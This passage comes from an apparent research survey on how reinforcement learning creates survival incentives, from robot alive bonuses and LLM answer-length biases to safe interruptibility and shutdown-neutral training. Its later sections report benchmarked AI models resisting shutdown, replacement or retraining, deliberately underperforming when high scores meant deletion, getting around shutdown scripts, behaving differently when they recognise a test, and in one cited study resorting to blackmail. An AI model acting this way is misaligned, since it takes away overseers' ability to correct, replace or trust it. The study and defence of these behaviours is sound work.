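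Honda and colleagues stabilise their critic by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. Their racing task has no true terminal states, so this lowers all values equally. In a task where falling ends the episode at a value of zero, it would add a survival weight of −(average reward)/(1 − γ), which would grow in magnitude as the agent learned to earn more reward. For a Hopper that earns 3 per step and doesn't fall, the weight is −300 at γ = 0.99, enough to cancel all the value the robot would lose by falling.

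Some mechanisms from earlier sections also change over time. A multiplier falls once the agent exceeds its requirement, and temperature tuning can turn an entropy bonus into a penalty. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls as it survives, which reduces the expected loss even if the value it assigns to living stays high. AIRL's early negative rewards fade as imitation improves, so the agent loses more by ending an episode.

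*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trains agents to adjust a search algorithm's settings, found that larger discount factors (γ) made learning less stable and generally worsened final results. This gives engineers a reason to stop raising γ well before it reaches 1.

### Measuring the growth

No study seems to have plotted, over a training run, how much value an agent loses when an episode ends and separated the causes of that loss. Honda and colleagues come close, having examined value estimates near collisions in simulation and found that ReBound reduced errors in those estimates. Most studies report episode length, but it is a poor substitute because it can rise either when the agent becomes more skilled or when the engineer loosens the rules for ending an episode.

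The measurement would be fairly simple in a simulator. A researcher could save the policy and critic at regular intervals and choose a fixed set of states from which the robot might fall. They could then run each saved policy many times from each state and average the returns of the runs that survive the next step. This average would give the true value of surviving, and the difference between it and the critic's estimate is what the critic still has to learn. Recalculating the returns with the original γ, rewards and termination rules would show how much the schedules contribute.

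After 10 sweeps from zero, the critic for the stumbling robot in the earlier table estimates a value of 11.6, while the true value is 25.2. By the end of training, the robot runs, γ has risen to 0.999, and the critic's estimate has settled at 1,501. About 14 of the 1,489 increase comes from the critic catching up to the true value, 248 from the better policy, and 1,228 from the higher γ.

The order of the calculation matters, though. Raising γ to 0.999 first adds only about 4, because the stumbling robot will soon fall anyway, so nearly all the growth appears to come from the better policy. A researcher would have to report both orders, or say that most of the growth comes from combining the two changes.

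The training task could test whether the growth affects behaviour by occasionally offering a choice between a safe action and one that earns slightly more but has a known risk of ending the episode. The largest risk that each saved policy takes would show how heavily it weights survival relative to reward. If the critic's values rise a hundredfold and this threshold stays the same, the growth was only a change of scale.

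## Answer length in the training of language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) describes this as a reinforcement learning task. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model writes a special end token or uses up its token budget. A model can therefore prolong its episode just by not writing the end token, which is much easier than keeping a robot upright.

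In the simplest case, the only reward is 1 for a correct finished answer, and γ is 1. The objective contains no survival term because there is no constant reward per token. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right now and 200 more tokens of checking would raise this to 60%, ending now lowers the expected reward by 0.1. If checking wouldn't help, all lengths have the same expected reward, and even a small term from elsewhere in training can determine how long the answer gets.

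### A penalty on every token

One such term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In training on human preferences, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the score usually arrives at the end of the answer while the penalty is spread over the tokens. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, use the reward

r_t = (score, on the end token only) − β log(new probability/original probability)

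A single token can increase the reward if the new model assigns it a lower probability than the original model did. But the average of the logarithm over the new model's own choices is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so each extra token lowers the reward on average unless the two models agree exactly. With β = 0.04 and an average divergence of 0.01 per token, the penalty is 0.04 for 100 tokens and 0.4 for 1,000 tokens. The longer answer must therefore be 36 percentage points more likely to be right to have the same expected reward.

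Ye and colleagues offset this with a bonus of −C/N for an answer of N tokens, which rises towards zero as N grows. Without the bonus, one Qwen model's answers grew longer in mathematics but not in coding, and a Llama model's answers did not grow longer in mathematics. With the bonus, answers consistently grew longer, though models often learned to increase it by repeating themselves.

The penalty favours ending only if training sums it over later tokens. In *Demystifying OPD* (2026), a student model learns from a teacher, and each token's reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. This reward is also never positive on average, but each update uses only the token's own reward, so the end token gets no credit for the penalties it avoids. Answers can then suddenly grow repetitive and lengthen until they hit the length limit.

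### Reward models that score long answers higher

A learned reward can instead favor longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of human or synthetic preferences. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Length therefore added roughly 0.006 to the reward per extra token, much like a small alive bonus. The share of the gain that length couldn't explain was larger on the other two datasets, at 27% and 53%.

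Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that only measured how close an answer came to 156 tokens. Simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The judges may themselves have favoured longer answers. But when the researchers balanced the WebGPT preferences by length, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had apparently learned little besides length.

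Tripling the drift penalty cut the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens but barely changed length on the other datasets. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests the reward model itself more cleanly, using school mathematics problems that each have a short right answer, a long right answer and a wrong one. Correctness is known, so scoring the wrong answer above a right one because of its length is an error.

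### Dividing by the length of the answer

A program can check the final answer to a math problem, so training needs no reward model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, and its answers still grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign of deeper reasoning, but Liu and colleagues argued that the loss function was partly responsible.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

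A = (reward − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

All tokens in an answer share the answer's advantage, A. The loss averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so each token in an answer of N tokens has weight A/N. Because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, this weighting has the same effect as rewarding the whole answer with A/N, if we ignore the limits on update size.

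Suppose a group has two right answers, one 100 tokens long and one 1,000, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1.

| Answer | Divided by its own length | Divided by a constant 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.001 |
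| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.010 | −0.001 |

A short answer gets ten times the reward of a long one when both are correct, and ten times the penalty when both are wrong.

This doesn't make all answers longer. The two short answers in the table cancel, and so do the two long ones, because advantages within a group add up to zero. The bias arises only if there is some sign, partway through an answer, of how it will turn out. If the reasoning has clearly gone wrong, a longer answer dilutes the penalty, and if it is going well, a shorter one concentrates the reward. *R²PO* (2026) reports a small measurement that fits this. Under GRPO, right answers stayed at 212 tokens while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. However, the measurement covers only 100 test questions, and the set of wrongly answered questions may also have changed.

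Dividing the loss by the answer's length, N, also divides each token's contribution to the update by N. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object that a longer answer also has more terms to add up, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. That is true of the loss's value, but not of each token's contribution to the update.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of answer length and drops the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school competition problems. Under both losses, answers got longer as the reward rose. After the reward gains slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter. This suggests that dividing by answer length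 caused some of the later growth, but that the early growth had another cause. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divided by answer length, although PPO's own formula doesn't.

### Corrections with their own biases

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in the example above then has a weight of 1/2,200, positive or negative. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses this recipe as its default.

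When every token has equal weight, longer answers have more influence on the update. If a group has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the wrong ones are twice as long, the wrong ones get twice the total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out this effect and concludes that neither averaging rule is fully satisfactory, since averaging per answer gives a 100-token answer as much weight as a 1,000-token one. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor also gives longer answers more total weight, as DAPO's divisor does, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's updates are also noisier.

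Another algorithm, GSPO, keeps the division by length but limits updates by whole answers instead of single tokens. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained the same vision-language model with both algorithms, changing only the loss. GRPO made the answers longer and GSPO made them shorter. They argue that GSPO shortens answers because its limits discard more wrong answers than right ones, which leaves the push towards short right answers unopposed. They correct this bias by multiplying each answer's loss by its length.

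The training data can reverse the effect. When they added a set of harder mathematics problems, GSPO made answers longer too.

### Scoring an answer that runs out of room

Training sets a maximum length, and an answer that reaches it usually has no final result to check. Scoring that answer as wrong treats the limit as a failure, much like the code that treated a robot's time limit as a fall. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an older version of this rule, which gives −1 to any answer without an end token, partly because the reward model has only learned to score text at that token. According to *PAEC* (2026), its limit of 3,072 tokens may implicitly discourage very long answers.

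*DAPO* raises the concern that this punishes sound reasoning for being long. Cut-off answers were first masked so that they no longer contributed to the update, and the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 30 to 36. A gradual penalty was added later, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. A right answer of 18,432 tokens then earns 0.5 instead of 1. Each extra token in this range lowers the reward by 1/4,096, so the penalty acts as a negative alive bonus there. It raised the score from 38 to 41, and the switch to equal weight per token added one more point. The changes were added one after another, so their measured gains might differ in another order.

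With masking, a model that can't solve a problem does better by running into the length limit than by giving a wrong answer. In the example group, a finished wrong answer has an advantage of −1, while a masked one counts as 0. In line with this, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that masking more of the cut-off answers made length grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30% of the eligible answers was enough to match the growth rate of masking them all. The most stable runs masked only some of the cut-off answers that were not known to be wrong and did not end in repetition.

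In *DLER* (2025), a simple penalty for answers cut off at the target length quickly shortened the model's answers, but they then grew back to that length. Early in training, the model learned nothing from about half the problems because all 16 of its answers to each one scored zero, mostly for being too long.

Current recipes handle long answers differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026) masks cut-off answers. During its training on coding problems, 11% to 28% of answers hit the limit of 64,000 tokens, so the developers doubled it. Fewer than 0.1% of answers then hit the new limit. Reward and test scores kept rising, as one would expect if the extra length was useful, but no parallel run kept the old limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead interrupts the reasoning after about 12,000 tokens by inserting a phrase that ends it, and leaves 2,048 tokens for the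 solution. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reduces the reward for right answers in proportion to their use of words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the reduction.

### A critic that makes stopping look good

PPO has a critic, and a badly initialized critic can make answer length collapse. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The program that checked the answers did not assess the reasoning, and there was no drift penalty, so neither could have favoured short answers. Length and accuracy still fell soon after training began.

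They traced this to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right if it stops now and a 60% chance if it continues, but the critic values the unfinished text at 0.2. Stopping then appears to gain 0.3, although it actually lowers the chance of being right by 0.1.

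Yuan and colleagues describe the same error through the advantages. PPO usually estimates a token's advantage as

δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ^2 δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + V(next state) − V(current state)

The critic's estimates rise as the answer nears its end, so most of the δ terms are positive even when the reasoning makes no progress. Early tokens have more of these terms ahead of them, so they receive the largest false advantages. According to Yuan and colleagues, this leads the model to favour tokens typical of early positions and write shorter answers.

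The factor λ also prevents training from correcting the critic. At the usual λ of 0.95, a token 100 steps from the end receives 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of the final reward, and a token 1,000 steps from the end receives effectively none.

Their remedy is to train the critic on answers from the fixed starting model before the main training begins, and to set λ to 1 for the critic only. With a context of 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME problems. Training the critic in advance raised this to 29.4% and stopped answer length from collapsing. Both changes together gave 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. Using λ = 1 for the policy as well brought the score back to 29.4%, so the decay is still useful for reducing noise in the policy's updates.

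### Does longer reasoning earn more, or does the loss favour it?

Fatemi and colleagues argue that answers grow longer during training mainly because of the loss. Their best evidence comes from training a small reasoning model with PPO on four problems it never solved. Every answer earned −0.5, so longer reasoning couldn't earn more, yet answers still grew longer. With λ = 0.95, the −0.5 affects the advantages of about the last 20 tokens, which sum to about −10. Averaged over the answer, that is −0.1 at 100 tokens and −0.01 at 1,000, so the average penalty shrinks as answers get longer. This explanation holds only if the critic hasn't learned to expect −0.5, because once it has, the advantages disappear.

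Under GRPO, answers to problems of this kind instead shrank to under 80 tokens. When all answers fail, every advantage is zero and only the drift penalty remains. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short answers incur less of this penalty, but the standard GRPO formula averages the penalty over each answer's tokens, so that explanation is uncertain.

On problems the model could sometimes solve, answers became shorter as accuracy rose, with either algorithm. Fatemi and colleagues then used PPO to train the same model on only eight solvable problems. Its average answer length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Accuracy dropped by one to three points on the three mathematics benchmarks and rose by 12.5 points on the fourth. Much of the original length was evidently unnecessary for earning reward. The claim that the loss is the main cause is too strong, however, because answers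 also grew under Dr. GRPO and these experiments used only a handful of problems.

Some common evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations. The small reasoning model's wrong answers on one benchmark averaged 11,519 tokens and its right ones 3,518, but hard problems produce both long answers and wrong ones. A fair comparison would use right and wrong answers to the same question. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on right answers only gave shorter outputs than training on right and wrong answers together, but leaving out the wrong answers changes both the length bias and what the model learns about the task. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated such a comparison with a length-corrected loss and found the same pattern in performance, so the length bias had not caused it.

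A third cause of longer answers affects questions the model has already mastered. In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model answered correctly at least seven times in eight and tracked them through the rest of training. Accuracy stayed roughly level, but by step 400 answers were 40% to 45% longer than the shortest average length at which the model had met the accuracy criterion. When every answer in a group is right, all advantages are zero, so neither the reward nor the division by length acts on that question directly. Wan and colleagues attribute the growth to the hard questions, which change parameters that all questions share. Training only on hard questions raised the excess length to between 50% and 58%, which supports this explanation. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that words such as "however" and "wait"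 also became more common in answers to questions the model always got right.

On mastered questions, their remedy instead trains the model to match a running average of its own earlier versions. This cut the excess from 19.0% to −3.7% on single-turn reasoning, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

Answers can also get shorter under GRPO. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), they shrank almost to nothing, apparently because the model could earn the reward without reasoning first. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) also reports that answers shortened quickly on one task when only the final answer earned a reward. Overall, the evidence suggests that useful reasoning drives much of the early growth in length, while the loss and shared parameters add length that doesn't increase the reward.

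A more direct test would interrupt saved versions of a model at several points in their reasoning and make them answer immediately. If accuracy drops, the missing tokens were contributing to reward. Running this test under both losses, on solvable and unsolvable problems, would show how much of the growth in answer length comes from each cause.

### An answer is not the system that writes it

The end token ends one answer, but the model's parameters remain, the computer keeps running, and the model can start on another question. A model that uses its whole token budget prolongs the episode in the formal sense but does nothing to preserve the system. Training a model to be brief also doesn't teach it to accept being switched off. To resist shutdown, a model would have to act against whatever could stop it, such as a script or an operator's command, and answer length doesn't measure that.

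## Interruption and shutdown

Operators sometimes have to stop a robot mid-task. If the robot is still learning, each stop becomes part of its experience, and it may learn to avoid places where people stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions give the robot more reason to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes in is still the more important job.

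Newspapers called the proposal for safely interruptible agents Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) objects that a kill switch is easy to install and that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

### How a learner counts an interruption

Orseau and Armstrong's idea is to treat an interruption as a temporary takeover. The operator forces the agent's next actions, and the agent then carries on. The effect on learning depends on the target. Q-learning bootstraps from the best next action, while SARSA, another old algorithm, uses the one the agent actually takes:

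SARSA target = r + γQ(s′, action taken next)

If the operator forces a poor action, SARSA uses that action's value to update its estimate for the previous step, which pulls the estimate down. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action instead, so the forced action doesn't affect that update.

Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or go to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second state, it can earn another 1 unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Suppose that both actions in the second state lead back to the first, that interruptions occur on half the visits, and that the agent has stopped exploring. The learned values in the first state are then:

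| Learner | Value of going | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 1.70 | 1.80 | Stay |
| Q-learning | 2.00 | 1.90 | Go |
| Q-learning, if an interruption ends the episode | 1.475 | 1.80 | Stay |

Under SARSA, the second state is worth 1.9 when the agent is free and 0.9 when it is interrupted, or 1.4 on average, so going there is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.70. The agent starts to avoid the second state once it is interrupted on more than 30% of visits.

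The last row shows the mistake that Pronovost and colleagues found in their lunar lander. If the code records the interruption as a termination on arrival in the second state, half the targets omit that state's value, and Q-learning also learns to avoid interruptions. Choosing Q-learning therefore does not by itself prevent this avoidance. The theory also applies better to pauses than to permanent shutdown, which actually ends the agent's rewards.

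Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions, and that SARSA in general does not. SARSA does converge to that policy with a small change, in which its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one forced by the interruption. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards and suitably shrinking learning rates. They also assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

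That last assumption conflicts with a reliable stop button, because an agent that is always stopped at the same place never learns what lies beyond it. In the proofs, the agent may therefore ignore some interruptions, provided its probability of obeying rises towards 1. One permitted schedule sets this probability to 1 − 1/log t after t steps. The agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which is worrying if they are meant to prevent accidents such as driving off a cliff.

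A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This behavior is wrong if the operator switches it off at 2 a.m. every night, because the agent should leave its work in good order before each shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

They also left open whether their approach extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO and GRPO, which are used to train language models. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) says that it does not. The paper cites a 2017 experiment in which Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed interruptions, while A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to resist them. It adds that safe interruptibility guarantees only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown. The trained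 policy might still avoid shutdown in a new situation.

### A survival term or an unfinished task

Instrumental self-preservation means staying on because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a robot whose goal is to deliver a parcel has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if its training never rewarded it for running. A survival term, by contrast, rewards an agent directly for continuing to run.

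Survival terms are a plausible cause of shutdown avoidance because they arise easily. Alive bonuses, terminal values of zero and critic errors all create them, often by accident, and they visibly change how simulated robots behave. A policy trained with these terms might still avoid termination after training. The case is weaker for language models, since their usual rewards contain no per-step constant and the end of an answer is not a shutdown.

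An agent can learn to delay shutdown for instrumental reasons, even when its reward doesn't accidentally favor survival. In a small example, Thornley and colleagues used an ordinary reward to train agents that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay the end of the episode. Only the coins gave reward, but the agents learned to press the button almost every time because a longer episode let them reach a more valuable coin.

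Some theorists argue that most goals would have this effect. Thorstad (2026) describes Krakovna and Kramar's version of the argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. It starts with an agent in an unfamiliar situation whose learned reward function makes shutting down its best choice. If the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for another unfamiliar state that the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer best when γ is close enough to 1. Both reward functions fit the training data equally well, and each additional state of this kind gives another reward function that fits the data but doesn't favor shutting down.

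Thorstad objects that the argument treats all these reward functions as equally likely. Models generalise from what they have learned, so a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Thorstad also points out that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing might do harm, so an agent that gives weight to human wishes could prefer to comply even if it would otherwise have stayed on. These are good objections to counting reward functions, but they don't show what a particular model has learned, because a habit of staying on could also generalise.

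The two explanations predict different things when the agent is no longer needed for the task. Suppose the parcel robot is at the loading bay, on the safe route with γ = 0.95, delivery doesn't end its episode, and an operator wants to switch it off. The table shows how much value the robot would lose, depending on what it has learned to value.

| What the robot values | Task unfinished | Replacement finishes it equally fast | Task already done |
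|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel's arrival, whoever carries it | 3.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own reward for delivering | 3.77 | 3.77 | 0 |
| Every further step, at 0.5 each | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Offering a replacement is not enough to test whether a robot has a survival term. The robot in the second row has no such term but still loses reward by handing over, because somebody else collects it. Running the test after the task is finished separates this robot from the one in the third row. Even then, it must be clear that no more work is coming, because otherwise staying on could help with the next task.

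### Training agents to be neutral about length

Thornley and colleagues propose a remedy that would work against either cause. Agents should prefer doing better to doing worse in episodes of the same length, but have no preference between episodes of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

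In training, the agent runs through the same environment many times and cannot tell the runs apart. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current episode length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest total coin value it could collect at that length. λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, suppose the agent has chosen the long episode in eight of its first ten runs. In the eleventh, a long episode multiplies the coin reward by 0.9^3 = 0.73, and a short one by 0.9^(−3) = 1.37.

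The agent can't alternate on purpose, because it doesn't know which run it is in. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much coin value as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove this, and the agents they trained came close to this policy. In the main grid, an episode lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. Neutrality, which has a maximum of 1, measures how evenly the agent chooses between the two lengths. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The new reward raised neutrality from 0.20 to 0.99 and lowered usefulness from 0.94 to 0.90.

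Designers won't always know m, the best possible result at each length, so Thornley and colleagues left it out in another grid and gave the coins unequal values. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. But 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time still reaches it.

Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent that picks episode lengths at random need not resist shutdown half the time. In practice, the agent would be choosing between uncertain outcomes, and under some further conditions it will treat the probability of each length as fixed. One condition is that it won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone who decides something by a coin toss wouldn't pay to bias the coin.

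In a test question from a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a model has to draft a speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. The model can spend effort to change these odds to 30% and 70%, but doing so lowers each score by 1.

| How the model counts the odds | Leave the odds alone | Change them |
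|---|---|---|
| Uses the new odds | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Treats 60% and 40% as fixed | 6.0 | 5.0 |

A model that maximises its expected score interferes with the shutdown, but a model that is neutral about episode length doesn't, because interfering lowers its score whether the episode is short or long.

### From grids to language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with PPO and A2C and tested them on grids they had not seen. Neutrality was about 0.75 for PPO and 0.77 for A2C, compared with zero under the ordinary reward. Usefulness was 0.74 for both, compared with 0.67 for PPO and 0.64 for A2C under the ordinary reward. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the random choices may have reduced overfitting.

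They also fine-tuned a small Llama language model and gave it a chance to influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. It did so on 47% of prompts, compared with 91% for a model trained on the ordinary reward. But each prompt had two options, so a model that had learned to answer at random would also do so about 50% of the time.

The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* largely answers this worry. It tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions like the one about the speech, before and after training. Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Random answering would have raised Llama's probability towards 0.5. Before training, influencing shutdown was each model's most likely answer on more than half the questions, but afterwards it almost never was. The training questions had no uncertain outcomes, so the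 models had generalised to some extent. Still, these are probabilities on multiple-choice answers, and a model working with real tools might behave differently.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality reduces performance. If a short episode offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, a neutral agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and expect neutral agents to be useful in the ordinary sense once outcomes are uncertain, but they had not yet tested this.

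Commenters on *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* raise two further objections. One is that such agents would be severely limited because they wouldn't invest, since an investment helps only if the agent runs long enough. This objection is weaker if the agent treats the odds of shutdown as fixed and maximises its expected score. In the speech example, preparation that lowered the early score to 3 but raised the late one to 12 would bring the expected score to 6.6, so the agent would prepare.

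The other objection is harder to answer. Deceiving people can improve an agent's results at every episode length, and avoiding shutdown may then be a side effect. A neutral agent won't accept worse results to stay on, but in this case it doesn't have to. The argument that neutral agents won't resist shutdown assumes that resistance worsens their results, and deception is a plausible exception.

Neutral training is meant as a backstop for agents that have learned bad goals, so it must be easier to get right than training for good goals. Cullen and colleagues think it may be, because a program can observe episode length directly and the rule is simple. They list this as a hypothesis to test.

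### How current models respond

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models from six developers. It defines self-preservation as behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses an agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, so that the agent can keep pursuing its goal. The paper attributes the incentive to the agent's objective rather than to a survival instinct, and makes no claim about intent. The definition therefore also covers an agent that keeps itself running to protect its users.

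In each of the 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, and the agent acts through simulated tools. The taxonomy has nine types of decision, including accepting shutdown, handing work to a replacement, accepting retraining and reporting its own fault, and eight pressures, such as the severity of the consequence for the agent. Self-preservation can take the form of open argument, delay, covert distortion or direct intervention. A language model judges the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules check the tool records for the step the person needed.

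Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the needed step never happened. The self-preservation rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models with the highest rates behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro often acted covertly or intervened, while Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly delayed, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count handing the decision back as delay because the person had delegated it, but they concede that doing so can be reasonable. Many operators would probably prefer that the agent return the decision to them.

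Among the nine decisions, shutdown ranked near the middle for how often agents resisted. They resisted most often, in 69% of episodes, when asked to give up access or computing power. An agent can lose some of either and keep running, so a simple preference for running longer doesn't explain the result. But access and computing power are useful for finishing almost any task.

Twelve of the scenarios have versions that lower one pressure at a time. With every pressure high, agents blocked the needed step in 24% of episodes. They showed self-preservation and cited their own fate in 10% of episodes, and cited the task in 12%. The table shows changes in percentage points.

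| Change to the scenario | Step blocked | Agent cites its own fate | Agent cites the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction instead of permanent deletion | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| Others can cover the work | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| Person asks for each check in turn | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| Person puts the people at risk first | −7 | +1 | −6 |

The second row resembles the test in which a replacement takes over the agent's work. Resistance falls when the work no longer depends on the agent, as the instrumental explanation predicts. But some resistance remains, and the cases in which the agent cites its own fate don't change, since those depend on what happens to the agent.

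Zhang and colleagues also wrote pairs of scenarios with the same decision but different consequences. Agents underperformed on purpose in 24% of knowledge tests when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing. This is the clearest sign that their own fate affects their behaviour. In another pair, agents asked to delete their memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. When a cost-cutting rule would have removed an ordinary tool, agents protected it at least as often as they protected themselves in the same position.

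### Why behaviour doesn't identify the cause

A model's behavior can depend on what will happen to it even if its training included no survival term. Language models learn from text in which people and fictional machines try to stay alive, and they may continue that pattern in scenarios that resemble it. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning kept returning to its assigned goal, which looked to Zhang and colleagues more like playing a role than protecting itself. They note that an agent playing a character that tries to stay alive could still do real harm.

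Unclear instructions can also make models appear to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials, but they had been told to finish the problems and had no instruction to allow the shutdown. Adding that instruction reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over everything else.

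In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, three models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions explained how to comply. They also stopped when told the reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace them and they would be erased. A strong survival motive should have made resistance more likely in that second case. This evidence suggests that the models in that experiment resisted because their task was unfinished, though the newer scenarios with deletion suggest a survival motive in some models.

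The reasons agents give are only partial evidence of why they act. Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, in 79 cases of self-preservation. The reasoning was mainly about the model's own survival in 35 of them, but the model told the person so in only 17. The reasoning may not match the real cause either.

Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, training text and instructions. The Qwen and Llama results are more useful because they compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. But that training was designed to reduce interference with shutdown, so the results show that reinforcement learning can weaken the tendency to interfere, and they don't show whether ordinary training creates it. A developer could test this by running identical shutdown scenarios on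 versions of a model saved before and after ordinary training on tasks. Repeating the training with and without a known survival term would then test whether that term contributes to the tendency.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. The reasoning described the episode as a probable test in 95% of Kimi K3's episodes and 98% of Qwen3.8-27B's, yet the models showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of those episodes. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that test awareness is unlikely to be the main cause. It mattered much more in an earlier study they cite, in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where its output described the situation as real and 6.5% of those where its output described it as a test. A low rate in a test that the model recognises may therefore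 understate how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.
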